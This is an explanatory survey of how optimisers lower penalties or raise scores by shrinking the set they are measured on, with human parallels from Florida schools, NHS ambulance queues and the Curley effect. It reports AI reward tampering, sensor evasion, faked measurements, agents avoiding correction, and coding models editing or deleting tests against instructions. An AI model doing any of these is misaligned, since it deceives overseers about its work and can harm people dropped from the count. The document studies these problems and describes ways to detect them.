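*Evolutionary Prediction Games* (Saig and Rosenfeld, 2025) isolates this effect by training a classifier once and never changing it. Groups that it classifies more accurately grow relative to the others. Average accuracy can then only rise or stay the same, and in the long run only the group with the highest accuracy remains. The fixed classifier cannot be pursuing a goal, so a rising score and a shrinking set of groups do not prove that a system planned either one.

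If the provider retrains the best possible classifier each round, several groups can in principle coexist, but any small disturbance ends the balance. One of Saig and Rosenfeld's experiments shows that the drift towards a single group can lower accuracy. They treated the original images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, as one group and their mirror images as the other. A network reached 93.5 per cent accuracy with an even mix, but 92.6 per cent when only one group remained. The simulated population still moved towards a single group, which a learner choosing its population for accuracy would have avoided.

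To keep the groups balanced, Saig and Rosenfeld trained the model as if any group above its target share were below it by the same amount. With a target of 50 per cent, a group at 60 per cent counts as 40. This restored the even mix in the simulation. They caution that their extinction results concern the long-run limit and assume that no outside force sustains a group.

A learner can also be rewarded for changing its users. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines when a learner will act on that incentive. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in an algorithm's inputs that the algorithm itself causes. For instance, a news recommender can make fewer errors in predicting clicks either by getting better at prediction or by driving away the readers who are hardest to predict.

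Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for a behaviour present if the behaviour would improve the learner's score. The incentive is revealed if the learner would pick up the behaviour given enough capacity and training, and hidden otherwise. It is pursued if the learner behaves that way. A recommender trained only on its immediate accuracy may never learn that today's recommendations affect who is still reading next month, so the incentive to drive some readers away stays hidden.

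Researchers tested whether a change in the training method could reveal an incentive for agents to improve their own future conditions. In one test, an agent chose at each step between two actions, one of which was to defect. Defecting gained half a point immediately but reduced the next step's reward by a full point. The researchers trained the agent to value only immediate reward, so it should have defected every time. Ordinary training usually produced this result. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the agents often gave up the immediate half point for the higher reward later. The reward was the same as before, but selection favoured learners that had improved their own future conditions.

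Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news recommender with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Readers visited more often if the top article interested them, and seeing a topic increased their interest in it. Within a few hundred steps, the mix of visitors typically collapsed to a single type. Population-based training raised accuracy faster and also changed the user base faster. Among learners of equal accuracy, it changed the user base more when accuracy was above 60 per cent and less when it was below.

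The researchers built the shift into this environment, so the collapse itself is not evidence about real news sites. They found that a different training method increased the shift even though the learner was scored on the same thing. The simulation also tracks each type's share of visits, not individual people who leave for good.

The proposed remedy was to move learners between copies of the environment, so that one learner's investment benefited the next learner to arrive. This worked well in the simple tests, apart from some failures with small populations, but not in the recommender simulation.

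Many penalised agents do not even have a short horizon to discourage them from accepting a penalty now in exchange for a smaller one later. An agent trained on future rewards is behaving as trained when it makes this trade.

People choosing between versions of the software can produce a similar effect, even if the software does no planning. Suppose a company tries two new versions of the speech recogniser. With version A, the losses stay the same, but half of the badly served users leave. Version B cuts those users' loss from 0.5 to 0.4, and everyone stays. The average loss among the remaining users is then 0.144 with A and 0.16 with B, so a company that compares only these averages keeps A.

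Working out why users left is harder in a real service, because people also leave for reasons unrelated to the model. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) presents a framework that combines changes caused by the model with changes that would happen anyway. *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (2026) considers users choosing between competing services. Each service learns only from the people who chose it and can become too specialised in serving them. Someone who switches to a rival disappears from the first service's error figures but may be better off.

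### Suspensions around test dates

Some schools appear to have removed pupils to improve their scores. David Figlio, an economist at the University of Florida, studied suspensions in Florida schools when the state judged schools by their test results. According to Education Week's *Suspensions Kept Fla. Low Scorers Out of Tests, Study Says* (2006), his data covered 41,803 incidents at 504 schools over four years. In every incident the school suspended two pupils, and in 60 per cent of incidents it punished one for longer than the other.

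Schools tended to punish low-scoring pupils more harshly than high-scoring ones all year, but the gap grew substantially during the testing period. The University of Florida's *Schools suspend poor students to raise test scores, study shows* (2006) explains that a low-scoring pupil on a long suspension was more likely to miss both the exam and the make-up dates, which raised the school's average. Figlio concluded that high-stakes testing had apparently led schools to try to "game the system".

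The timing suggests deliberate removal. A general bias against weak pupils could explain a year-round gap in punishment, but not why the gap widens around the test. Comparing two pupils from the same incident also rules out the explanation that weak pupils were involved in more incidents at that time. Still, Figlio inferred the motive from the pattern of punishments. The wider gap could come from longer suspensions for weak pupils, shorter ones for strong pupils, or both, and each would help the school's average.

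These pupils only had to be absent on the test dates, so the schools did not need to reclassify them or expel them permanently. An AI agent whose software counts people at predictable times could likewise gain if some of them were briefly absent. The suspensions are evidence that people who understand a scoring rule may exploit it by removing others, but they do not show whether an AI agent would learn to do the same.

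Under a 2002 change, Florida rewarded schools for improvement instead of overall performance. A spokeswoman for the state's Department of Education told Education Week that keeping weak pupils out of the test would no longer help. The change removes the reason to exclude a low-scoring pupil who improves as much as everyone else. But if the improvement figure includes only pupils who take the test, a school could still raise it by excluding those it expects to improve least.

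## Keeping agents out of view or out of the model

The suspended Florida pupils still belonged to their schools, but the schools' scores excluded them. Similarly, a worker can stay within earshot of the robot but no longer be counted in its penalty. This happens if the robot's sensors don't detect him, or if they do but the software doesn't treat him as someone the penalty protects. He still suffers from the noise, which he would escape if he left the workshop.

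### What the sensors miss

An agent rarely has access to the full state of its environment. It works from observations, such as camera images, which show only part of the state and can be wrong. Researchers model this partial observability with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent never receives the state itself, only an observation that depends on it. A penalty that counts only the workers in view depends on the observation, so a worker behind a partition who loses 8 points adds nothing to the penalty.

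*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) illustrates the problem with an office-cleaning robot that earns reward for not seeing any messes. The robot could close its eyes, cover the messes, or hide from people so that nobody can tell it about new ones. Capping the reward would not help, because a robot with its eyes closed collects no more than the normal reward for a clean office. A penalty for harm the robot sees people suffer has the same weakness, since it is zero when the robot sees nobody.

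A detection can fail because the person has moved out of range, because the sensor has moved, or because the reading no longer matches what is in front of the sensor. The robot loses a different number of points by causing each of these. Moving workers out of sight one by one works like the removals in the earlier example, which benefited the robot only if each lost it less than 2 points. Turning the camera away hides all three workers at once, and would lose the robot no more points if there were thirty. If turning the camera loses the robot C points in total, the short route scores 10 − C and the detour scores 4, so the robot gains by turning the camera whenever C is below 6. The penalty is then 0, although the three workers still lose 12 points between them.

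The robot may need the camera for its own work, which raises C. If driving half-blind loses it 7 points through collisions and dropped parts, it takes the detour. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) makes the general point that an agent that shares its observations with the reward function has a reason to keep them informative, and loses that reason if the two use different observations. Giving the penalty its own camera may therefore strengthen the robot's incentive to interfere with that camera.

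### Reward tampering

Everitt and his co-authors use the term reward tampering for inappropriate influence on the process that produces the reward. An agent can tamper with the reward function, the program that turns information about the world into a number, or with the input to that program. Reinforcement learning theory puts this process outside the agent's environment, but *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a general-purpose agent's environment includes the computer that stores the reward.

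For tampering with the input, Everitt and colleagues write the observation at time t as

Oₜ = O(Sₜ; Θₜ)

where Sₜ is the state and Θₜ describes how the relevant features of the state show up in the observation. The agent tampers if it pushes Θₜ outside the range that the designer intended. Some variation is normal, as when an agent turns its head. This matters for a penalty that uses a current set. Damaging the camera would be tampering, but choosing a route on which the camera happens to face the wall might not be. The robot can shrink the set with movements that its designer would have allowed.

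One of their gridworlds shows the effect of a corrupted reading. An agent is meant to bring diamonds to a goal area, and its reward is the number of diamonds in its latest view of that area. It sees only four cells at a time. By visiting a special cell, it can add a fake diamond to its view. It earns the most by filling its whole view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal. In the workshop, the equivalent would be taping a picture of an empty room to the camera lens.

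One possible remedy is to compute the reward from the whole history of actions and observations. If some fixed way of acting reliably does the task, there is a reward function that rewards only that behaviour. But a designer who could write this function could usually program the behaviour directly. Amodei et al. likewise note that a suitable function always exists but is often too complicated to use.

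Another remedy, which Everitt and colleagues take from the AI researcher Bill Hibbard, is to compute the reward from the agent's beliefs about the state. A robot that saw a worker walk behind a partition would still believe he was there, and the penalty would still include him. The robot would then gain little by turning its camera away, at least at first. This works only if the reward function interprets the beliefs correctly and some observations reveal what has happened. If the robot never looks behind the partition again, its belief will gradually come to reflect only how long workers usually stay there.

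These results come from causal diagrams. If no path leads from an action through the sensor to the reward, the agent has no incentive to tamper by that route. If there is such a path, the agent may have an incentive, but experiments are needed to find out whether a trained agent will act on it.

### What trained agents do with faulty readings

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, trained agents in seven simulated tasks where they could gain reward without doing the intended work. In one, an agent waters tomatoes that dry out at random, but a bucket makes every cell look like a watered tomato. In two others, a walking or running robot receives a bonus when it moves in a way that makes a sensor fail. Ordinary learning algorithms learned to exploit the faults.

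The proposed safeguard examines each new experience whose reward differs from what the agent expected. It trains two temporary copies of the agent, one with the experience and one without, and scores both using the agent's current estimates of reward. If the copy that learned from the experience scores lower, the program discards the experience. In experiments by Opryshko and co-authors, agents with this safeguard performed about as well on the intended tasks as agents trained on the true reward.

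In the tomato task, the safeguard worked only when the researchers also supplied a model of the environment that tracked which tomatoes were really wet. A robot that counts workers would similarly need a model in which people continue to exist when the camera no longer shows them.

*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) describes a simpler test. An agent learned to get through a locked door in a small gridworld, helped by an extra reward signal that an automated search had found. It solved the task in all 20 training runs, but in only 4 of 20 when the researchers added a free action that reset the signal. Late in training, it typically used the reset more than 45 times per episode. The paper calls this count weak evidence of tampering, because long, failed episodes leave time for many resets. The drop in solved runs is clearer evidence. Neither experiment involved harm to others,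 so they show that learning agents exploit faulty signals, not that an agent would hide people from a penalty.

### Detecting false measurements

If designers cannot remove the incentive, they can try to detect false readings. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) studies measurement tampering, in which an AI system manipulates several measurements so that they all indicate success although the desired outcome has not occurred. The paper provides four text datasets for testing ways to detect it.

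Each dataset has a trusted part, which contains simple cases with correct measurements. It also has an untrusted part, in which some measurements are false and the detector is not told which. In the easiest dataset to work with, each case is a short computer program that may remove a diamond from a vault. Three measurements check for something shiny, something hard and the word "Diamond" in the vault's description. In a fake positive, all three are positive even though the diamond is gone. The training data contained 5,000 trusted programs and 20,000 untrusted ones, a tenth of which were fake positives. The other datasets use stories about an AI system with a profit target and an auditor, rewritten texts, and computer programs with incomplete tests.

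The score is the AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen real success ranks above a randomly chosen fake one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. One of the better methods learns from cases where the measurements disagree, which suggests that something has interfered with some of them. It then looks for similar signs in cases where they all agree. One benefit of independent counts in a workshop is that they can disagree in this way, for example when a camera shows nobody but a door counter has recorded three arrivals.

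This method did best on the stories and beat the simple baselines on the rewritten texts, but on both it did well below a detector trained on the true answers. On the diamond programs, four methods beat the baselines, though the paper's text and summary table differ on how close they came to the detector trained on the true answers. On the programs with incomplete tests, no method improved much on the baselines. Roger and colleagues added the false measurements to the datasets by design, rather than having an agent learn to produce them, and a detector might do worse against an agent that had learned to.

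Later results also vary widely between tasks. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) covers the related problem of recognising when a language model is behaving abnormally. On arithmetic, the best detectors reached an AUROC of 1 with models from both Mistral and Meta. On questions about population, the average detector scored 0.91 with the Mistral model but 0.49 with the Meta model, which is no better than guessing. The averages are more useful here because someone without the true answers would not know which detector was best.

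The newest test concerns AI agents that rewrite their own harness, the software that runs them, scores them and records the results. In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) planted harmful edits in real records of such changes and paired each with a harmless edit in the same place. When they asked language models whether a given edit was tampering, the best model, Claude Opus 5, was right 90.4 per cent of the time. Finding the edits without a hint was harder, and the models located between 24.8 and 86.7 per cent of them.

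One of the seven rules that an edit could break requires every necessary member of a set to be present when the harness makes a judgement. Breaking it, for example by deleting tests, is similar to shrinking the count of agents. When Wang and colleagues audited published runs of five systems, violations of this rule made up 22 per cent of the 166 findings for one of them, the Darwin Gödel Machine. This is some evidence that systems which can edit their own evaluation leave out things that should count, although these are tests and records, not people. The figures depend on the judgement of a single language model, which had found about three quarters of the planted edits and wrongly flagged 6.3 per cent of the harmless ones. The categories also don't separate deliberate edits from accidental ones, so a finding may be an ordinary programming mistake.

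### Patients waiting outside the count

English hospitals offer a human example of leaving people in need out of a measurement. In the early 2000s, the government set a target for emergency departments to admit, transfer or discharge patients within four hours. Citing the Commission for Health Improvement, then the health service's inspectorate, Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood wrote in 2006 that some patients had to wait in ambulances outside until the hospital was confident of seeing them within four hours.

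Keeping patients waiting in ambulances improved the hospital's figures without helping the patients. Other people could lose out too, because an ambulance in a queue cannot answer another call. The reports are evidence that this happened, but they do not show how often. Ambulances also queue when a department is full, so a long queue does not by itself show that a hospital was protecting its figures.

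The NHS eventually changed its rules for the statistic to count each wait from handover or 15 minutes after the ambulance arrived, whichever was earlier, so a hospital could hide at most 15 minutes of it. The equivalent for the robot would be to count a worker from the moment he enters the building, whether or not the camera has detected him.

### Counting someone as part of a person

A robot can also see a worker clearly and still fail to count him. Detection software usually produces a number, not a yes or no. Let qⱼ be a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how far the software treats j as someone the penalty protects. The penalty is then

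Σ qⱼ · ℓⱼ

and its slope with respect to qⱼ is ℓⱼ, the person's loss. Lowering q by a tenth therefore saves 0.8 points for a worker who loses 8, but only 0.2 for one who loses 2. Any process that adjusts these numbers to reduce the penalty pushes hardest against counting the person who suffers most.

| q for the worst-hit worker (loss 8) | q for the other worker (loss 2) | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
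| 0.9 | 0.9 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 8.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 5.8 |

Nobody's situation differs between the rows.

Neural networks usually adjust q indirectly. They compute a score z, which can be any number, and convert it to q with the function 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The slope of the penalty with respect to z is ℓ · q · (1 − q). At q = 0.9 this is 0.72 for the worst-hit worker and 0.18 for the other, so the ratio is still four to one. The slope grows as the detector becomes less certain, reaching 2 for the worst-hit worker at q = 0.5. If the detector is much surer about one person than another, the order can reverse. With q at 0.99 for the worst-hit worker and 0.6 for the other, the slopes are about 0.08 and 0.48, and training would first discount the worker with the smaller loss.

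Some software counts a person fully if q is above a threshold and not at all if it is below. A small change in q then usually leaves the penalty the same, so gradual training gets no signal. A process that compares whole detectors would still favour one that put the worst-hit worker below the threshold, which would cut the penalty from 10 to 2.

### When training can lower the count

The push matters only if the penalised return can influence the numbers q. Joint training can create this link, because the same process adjusts the detector and the robot's behaviour to raise the total score. Selection can also create it, as with the company that chose between two speech recognisers. An engineer who keeps whichever detector gives the robot the best score will tend to keep one that overlooks people the robot harms.

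Training on labelled images pulls the other way. Suppose the detector pays −λ · ln q for each person whom a human has labelled as someone to count, in addition to the penalty β · q · ℓ. For a fixed loss, the total is lowest at

q = λ / (β · ℓ)

or at q = 1 if this ratio is above 1. With λ = 4 and β = 1, the detector counts the worker who loses 2 fully and the worker who loses 8 by half. If the second worker's loss doubles to 16, his q falls to 0.25. The penalty for him is 4 in both cases. Once the detector has adapted, the robot pays nothing extra for any harm to a person beyond 4 points. A real network cannot choose q separately for each person, but it could learn to discount whatever the worst-hit people have in common, such as standing close to the machine.

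None of this happens if the designers train the detector separately, choose it for its accuracy and freeze it before the robot starts to learn, because the robot's score then has no influence on how the detector works. The problem also doesn't arise when a model learns to predict the penalty and the correct value comes from an outside count, because an underestimate is then an error like any other. The objective in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* takes the set of humans as given, so it has no such weights.

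Amodei and colleagues suggested training a reward function in advance and keeping it fixed, as a defence against agents that influence their own reward. They noted that this prevents the function from being corrected later. Opryshko and colleagues tested a frozen reward model without their safeguard. In five of the seven tasks, agents using it did as well as those that learned from the true reward. The frozen model failed where it contained errors. In one run, the agent's predicted return rose far above what it could achieve, while its true performance collapsed.

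Freezing the detector keeps training from creating new errors, but the robot can still exploit the old ones. If a frozen detector gives a worker a q of 0.9 in good light and 0.5 in poor light, the robot lowers its penalty by 3.2 points by disturbing him where the light is poor.

Designers who want to keep updating the detector can have the agent evaluate its plans using the current version. A plan that would lead to a more lenient count tomorrow then gains nothing, because the agent judges the outcome by today's values of q. Everitt et al. call this current-RF optimisation, where RF stands for reward function. They distinguish two forms of it, which behave differently when the current function is wrong.

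In their example, an agent begins with a reward for collecting rocks, although the user wants diamonds. The reward function is corrected if the agent walks past the user. An agent that considers how a correction would change its later behaviour avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. One that plans as if its current reward function would stay in force has no reason to avoid the user, and ends up collecting diamonds. A workshop robot of the first kind would have a reason to stop anyone from fixing its detector if the detector overlooked apprentices. A robot of the second kind would accept the correction, but would also do nothing to protect a good detector from a harmful change.

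### Pupils in another category

Florida's schools again provide a human parallel. The scores of pupils in certain special education categories did not count towards a school's rating, so a school could improve its rating by moving a weak pupil into one of these categories. The pupil stayed in the building and might still sit the same test.

A 2002 study by Figlio and the economist Lawrence Getzler used records of individual pupils from several large Florida counties. After the state introduced its high-stakes test, schools classified pupils from poor families and pupils with low earlier scores as disabled at significantly higher rates. The pattern was concentrated in schools with many poor pupils.

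The schools thus tended to reclassify the pupils whose scores would have hurt them most, much as we would expect from the slope of the penalty. But as with the suspensions, staff could act deliberately, whereas a detector would drift through training or selection without anyone intending it. Some of the pupils may also have needed special education, and the new test may have revealed this. Reclassifying them could have given them extra help as well as excluding them from the school's score.

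## The link to specification gaming

The Florida schools that moved weak pupils into uncounted categories followed the state's rule as written but defeated its purpose. When an AI system does this, researchers call it specification gaming or reward hacking. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". The term also covers people, such as a student who copies someone else's homework to get a good mark. A robot that removes workers from a current set would be gaming its objective in a narrower way, by changing who belongs to the set its score depends on.

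Most of the evidence on this kind of gaming comes from software tests. Programmers often accept code once every test passes, and a coding agent (a language model that edits files and runs commands) can often change the tests as well as the code.

### Scores over a set that the system can edit

The statement "Nobody in this room has been harmed" is false only if the room contains a harmed person. If the room is empty, the statement is therefore true, and logicians call it vacuously true. Python follows the same rule and returns "true" when a program checks whether every item in an empty list meets a condition.

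The rule is useful when a program checks a long list by splitting it in two and requiring both parts to pass. An empty part has to count as passing, or the program would reject lists that contain no faults. Similarly, the total harm over an empty set is 0, because adding an empty group to another group should leave the total unchanged.

Removing members from a set can never turn "every member passes" from true to false, because any failing member of the smaller set was already in the larger one. An optimiser can exploit this without understanding it, because it tries changes and keeps those that score well, and deleting a failing member is often a smaller change than repairing it. For example, if a program fails three of its ten tests, deleting those three means that every remaining test passes.

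| Score | All ten tests | Three failing tests deleted | All ten deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every test passes | false | true | true |
| Share of tests passed | 70% | 100% | undefined |
| Number of tests failed | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Number of tests passed | 7 | 7 | 0 |

Only the last score, the number of tests passed, gives a coding agent no reason to delete tests. A side-effect penalty is more like the number of tests failed, because it adds up harm. To match the last score, a designer would have to reward the robot for each unharmed worker in view. The robot would then have a reason to keep workers in view, but also to bring in more of them, much as a coding agent could pass more tests by writing trivial ones.

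### Programs that evolved the trick

Early examples come from digital evolution, in which software makes randomly altered copies of candidate solutions and keeps the ones that score best. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from researchers in the field. Several concern GenProg, a tool that repairs faulty programs by evolving changes to them and scores each repaired program by the number of tests it passes.

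MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg on a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. The tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list every time, which passed because it had no numbers out of order. The set of tests stayed the same, and deleting tests would not have raised the score, which was the number of passes. The loophole was in each test, which checked every number in the output while the program controlled how many numbers there were.

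In another experiment, candidate programs scored well if their output was close to a target stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates got perfect scores at once, although they were clearly broken. One had deleted the target files, which made the scoring program give every candidate full marks. If one robot removed a worker from a register it shared with other robots, the penalty would likewise fall for all of them.

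One anecdote does involve getting rid of other agents. In 1997, students in an AI class at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe tournament on an infinite board. One program, an evolved neural network, won many games by opening with a move extremely far away. Its opponents enlarged their internal boards to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the game. The network's score included no penalty for what happened to the other programs, so it gained from the forfeits and not from having less harm counted against it.

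These stories show that blind search can find such loopholes. They are not evidence of how often it does, because Lehman and co-authors chose them from 90 submissions for being surprising.

### How often coding agents tamper with tests

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes three ways a coding agent can get past a failing test without changing the set of tests. In the first, the submitted code ends the test process before any check has run, so the set of completed checks is empty. In the second, the code returns an object that compares as equal to whatever the test checks it against, so every check runs but none can fail. In the third, the code changes the report to show failed tests as passed. Only the first resembles emptying the workshop. The other two are more like a robot that leaves everyone in the count and falsifies their losses.

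Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured cheating with coding tasks that a model could pass only by breaking its instructions. They took 349 bug-fixing tasks from real software projects and 103 self-contained programming problems, and made two versions of each. In the one-off version, they changed the expected answer in one test so that, for example, a function that should return 4 had to return 5. In the conflicting version, they kept the correct test and added one that contradicted it. They instructed the models not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if they found a flawed one.

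OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the one-off bug-fixing tasks and 54 per cent of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9 per cent of the one-off programming problems. The models also cheated in different ways. On the conflicting bug-fixing tasks, Anthropic's Claude models and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79 per cent of their successful cheats. GPT-5 and o3 divided theirs among four methods: editing tests, redefining what "equal" means, counting calls to answer the same question differently the second time, and writing special cases for the tests.

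Deleting a test would count as editing, but so do changes that leave the number of tests the same. In one example, Claude Sonnet 3.7 kept a failing test but reversed what it checked. The share of cheats that shrank the set of tests is therefore at most the share that edited tests, and may be much lower.

Newer models cheat less often on tests of this type, but they still cheat often. According to *Reward Hacking*, a third-party summary, Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5 per cent of a set of impossible coding problems, and on 20 per cent when the prompt warned against it. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 were 45 and 37.5 per cent. These rates include every kind of cheating.

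*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) counted deletions separately. It gave three commercial coding agents programming problems in a folder that also held the test cases and the script that ran them, which the agents could edit. On the 145 problems with sound tests, Google's Gemini CLI deleted the test file in 3.4 per cent of cases, while OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code never did. But Gemini's solution was correct every time it deleted the file, so it had nothing to gain. Gabor and colleagues think it had learned in training to clean up test files it had created. The set shrank in these cases without any gaming, just as a worker may leave the workshop for reasons unrelated to the penalty.

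The agents did cheat on nine further problems whose tests were faulty or too narrow. Each agent wrote expected answers directly into its program for two to four of the nine. No agent edited or deleted a test.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Qwen Team at Alibaba, gives a further estimate from training logs, based on an automated review of a model's attempts at bug-fixing tasks from its training data. Counting skipped tests as tampering, the model tampered with the tests in 3.7 per cent of attempts and with the software that ran them in 8.3 per cent. These attempts succeeded 47 and 41 per cent of the time respectively, compared with 60 per cent for all attempts.

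The team had already closed several loopholes and takes the low success rates as a sign that this helped. The model may also have turned to tampering mainly on tasks it could not solve, and the correlation is consistent with both explanations. When the model looked up an existing solution, it succeeded 72 per cent of the time with the full set of tests in place.

Whether an agent gains from tampering with tests depends on when the grader decides which tests count. *FrogNano* (2026) describes an evaluation in which the grader discards the agent's changes to certain test files, puts in its own hidden versions and then runs the tests, so an agent gains nothing by deleting one of those files. The paper therefore records separately whether an agent tried to cheat and whether the attempt could have changed its score. Zhong and colleagues found that restoring the original tests before scoring worked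 well against Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests, but did not stop models from writing special cases or redefining equality. Preventing a robot from altering the set of agents its penalty counts would leave similar gaps if the robot could still influence the recorded losses.

Zhong and colleagues found that letting models end a task by asking for human help also reduced cheating for some of them. On the conflicting bug-fixing tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12 per cent. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

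Deleting a test is often legitimate in everyday programming, for instance when the feature it checked no longer exists. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) summarises an earlier comparison of 6,582 proposed code changes made with the help of coding agents and 3,122 with no sign of an agent. When code and tests changed together, the agent-supported proposals more often added tests, while the others more often modified or deleted existing tests. This counts against the idea that agents routinely delete tests in ordinary work. It is weaker evidence of what they attempt, because developers may have rejected bad deletions before submitting the code.

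It is also unclear whether more capable models cheat more. Zhong and colleagues found that stronger models generally did, but *SpecBench* (2026), which covers longer software projects, reports more reward hacking in weaker models. Some agents in that study stored the visible tests in a lookup table instead of writing the real program, which is another form of cheating that does not shrink the set of agents the penalty tracks.

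### Avoiding the moment of measurement

An agent can also escape a penalty by preventing the measurement, even if everyone stays in the counted set. For example, the agent that Alamdari and colleagues designed may do better by never finishing, because its reward includes α₂ · F only at a terminal state.

Suppose every step takes 1 point from the agent, α₁ is 1 and the discount factor is 0.9. An agent that never finishes loses 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which adds up to 10. An agent that finishes after T steps gets

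−10 + 0.9^T · (10 + α₂ · F)

If α₂ · F is −15, finishing after five steps gives about −12.95, so running forever is better. The same holds for every T, because the bracket is negative whenever α₂ · F is below −10. A designer who raises α₂ to protect others more strongly can therefore end up with an agent that never completes its task.

Their Proposition 1 is the guarantee mentioned earlier. It requires no discounting (γ = 1), a negative reward for the acting agent everywhere, and at least one policy that is certain to terminate. Under these conditions, if F is the expected-return version, every optimal policy terminates with probability 1.

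The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an optimal policy might never terminate. Then from some state there is a positive probability that the agent goes on forever. If it does, it loses points at every step, and without discounting these losses add up to minus infinity, so the value of that state is also minus infinity. A policy that is certain to terminate has a finite value from every state, so the first policy was not optimal. In the example, finishing after five steps now gives −5 − 15 = −20, which is better than an endless loss.

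The argument also needs α₁ to be above zero, because otherwise the agent's own losses drop out of the total. Any finite F will do, so the argument would work for the other two versions as well. The conditions are restrictive, because most reinforcement learning uses discounting and many robots lose nothing by waiting. Such a robot scores 0 if it never finishes, and will prefer that whenever the final penalty is larger than the reward for the task. Alamdari and colleagues repeated the warning in their 2024 paper and again answered it with Proposition 1.

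Even where the proposition holds, the agent can choose when to finish. Suppose an engineer computes F from whoever is present at the end, and the robot has already caused a loss of 8 points to a worker whose shift ends in five steps. If the robot waits for him to go home, it loses 5 points but avoids losing 8. It still terminates, as the proposition requires, and it finishes with a smaller set even though nobody has pushed the worker out.

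Digital evolution has produced similar evasions. Charles Ofria wanted to stop simulated organisms from evolving faster replication. After each mutation, he measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment and eliminated it if it was faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test inputs and stop replicating there, so they passed the test and replicated quickly elsewhere. When Ofria made the test inputs resemble normal conditions, the organisms no longer always performed the tasks that sped up their replication, so some of them still passed. He succeeded by tracking replication rates along each line of descent during normal operation. The corresponding change to a side-effect penalty would be to measure losses throughout the task instead of only at the end.

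### From test files to people

These cases are good evidence that optimised systems exploit a set they can edit. Both blind evolution and language models explicitly told not to touch the tests did this. The cases do not show that an agent penalised for harming people would remove people, and the rates for coding agents cannot be used to estimate how often it would.

An agent can delete a test with a single command, and the test stays deleted. Removing a worker usually takes more effort, and he can resist or call for help, so the removal condition will often fail. The difference in effort is much smaller for removals that happen inside software, such as dropping a name from a register or marking someone as absent.

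Training may also matter. Developers train language models to avoid harming people, so a model that edits a test file against instructions might still refuse to lock someone out of a building. A simple reinforcement learner has no such training to protect the workers and learns only from its reward. If a missing worker and a missing test affect that reward in the same way, nothing else would lead the learner to treat them differently.

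The models also had to either cheat or fail on the impossible tasks. A robot with an easy detour, however, can keep its penalty low without cheating, and it may never try anything else.

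## The link to gerrymandering and other ways of shaping an electorate

A mayor seeking re-election depends on the city's voters, and the mayor's decisions affect who lives there. The workshop robot is in a similar position if its penalty uses a current set, because it can change which workers are in it. Both the mayor and the robot can get a better result by treating people well or by changing whose treatment counts.

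Removing agents from the set is closer to driving opponents out of a city or striking their names off the voter roll than to gerrymandering. In gerrymandering, a party draws the boundaries of electoral districts to its own advantage, which leaves every voter on the roll and changes only how votes are grouped.

### Driving opponents out of a city

Politicians can raise their supporters' share of the electorate with policies that make the whole city poorer. Glaeser and Shleifer (2005), in *The Curley Effect*, named this strategy after James Michael Curley, a four-time mayor of Boston who relied on poor Irish voters and was openly hostile to the city's richer English Protestants.

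Suppose a city has 40,000 Irish and 60,000 English voters, and 80 per cent of the Irish and 20 per cent of the English support the mayor. He gets 44,000 of the 100,000 votes and loses. He then taxes the English and gives the money to the Irish. Half of the English leave, his support among the rest falls to 15 per cent, and his Irish support rises to 82 per cent. He now wins with 37,300 of the 70,000 votes, or 53 per cent, although he has 6,700 fewer votes than before. A vote share is a kind of mean, so it rises when voters less favourable to him than the average leave.

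In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, each member of the other group pays a tax q, and each member of the mayor's group receives σ · π · q. Here π is the size of the other group divided by the size of the mayor's, and σ is the fraction of the money that redistribution does not waste. Voters respond to group loyalty, to what the mayor's policies did for them and to personal taste. If personal tastes follow a uniform distribution, a small tax raises the mayor's expected vote share when

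−π′(0) · v₀ / (π(0) · (1 + π(0))) > (1 − σ) · v₁′(0) / (2 · (1 − p))

On the left, −π′(0) is how fast the other group shrinks relative to the mayor's as the tax rises from zero, and v₀ is the strength of group loyalty. On the right, v₁′(0) is how strongly voters react to gains and losses from policy, and p is the probability that the challenger comes from the mayor's own group.

In one example, the two groups are equal in size, waste is 20 per cent, v₀ and v₁′(0) are both 1, and p is one half. A tax of 0.1 then helps the mayor if it lowers the number of English voters per 100 Irish voters by more than about 4. Without waste, the votes the tax gains among the Irish offset those it loses among the English, so the mayor benefits if any English voters leave. If the challenger is certain to be Irish too, group loyalty gives the mayor no advantage and the strategy fails.

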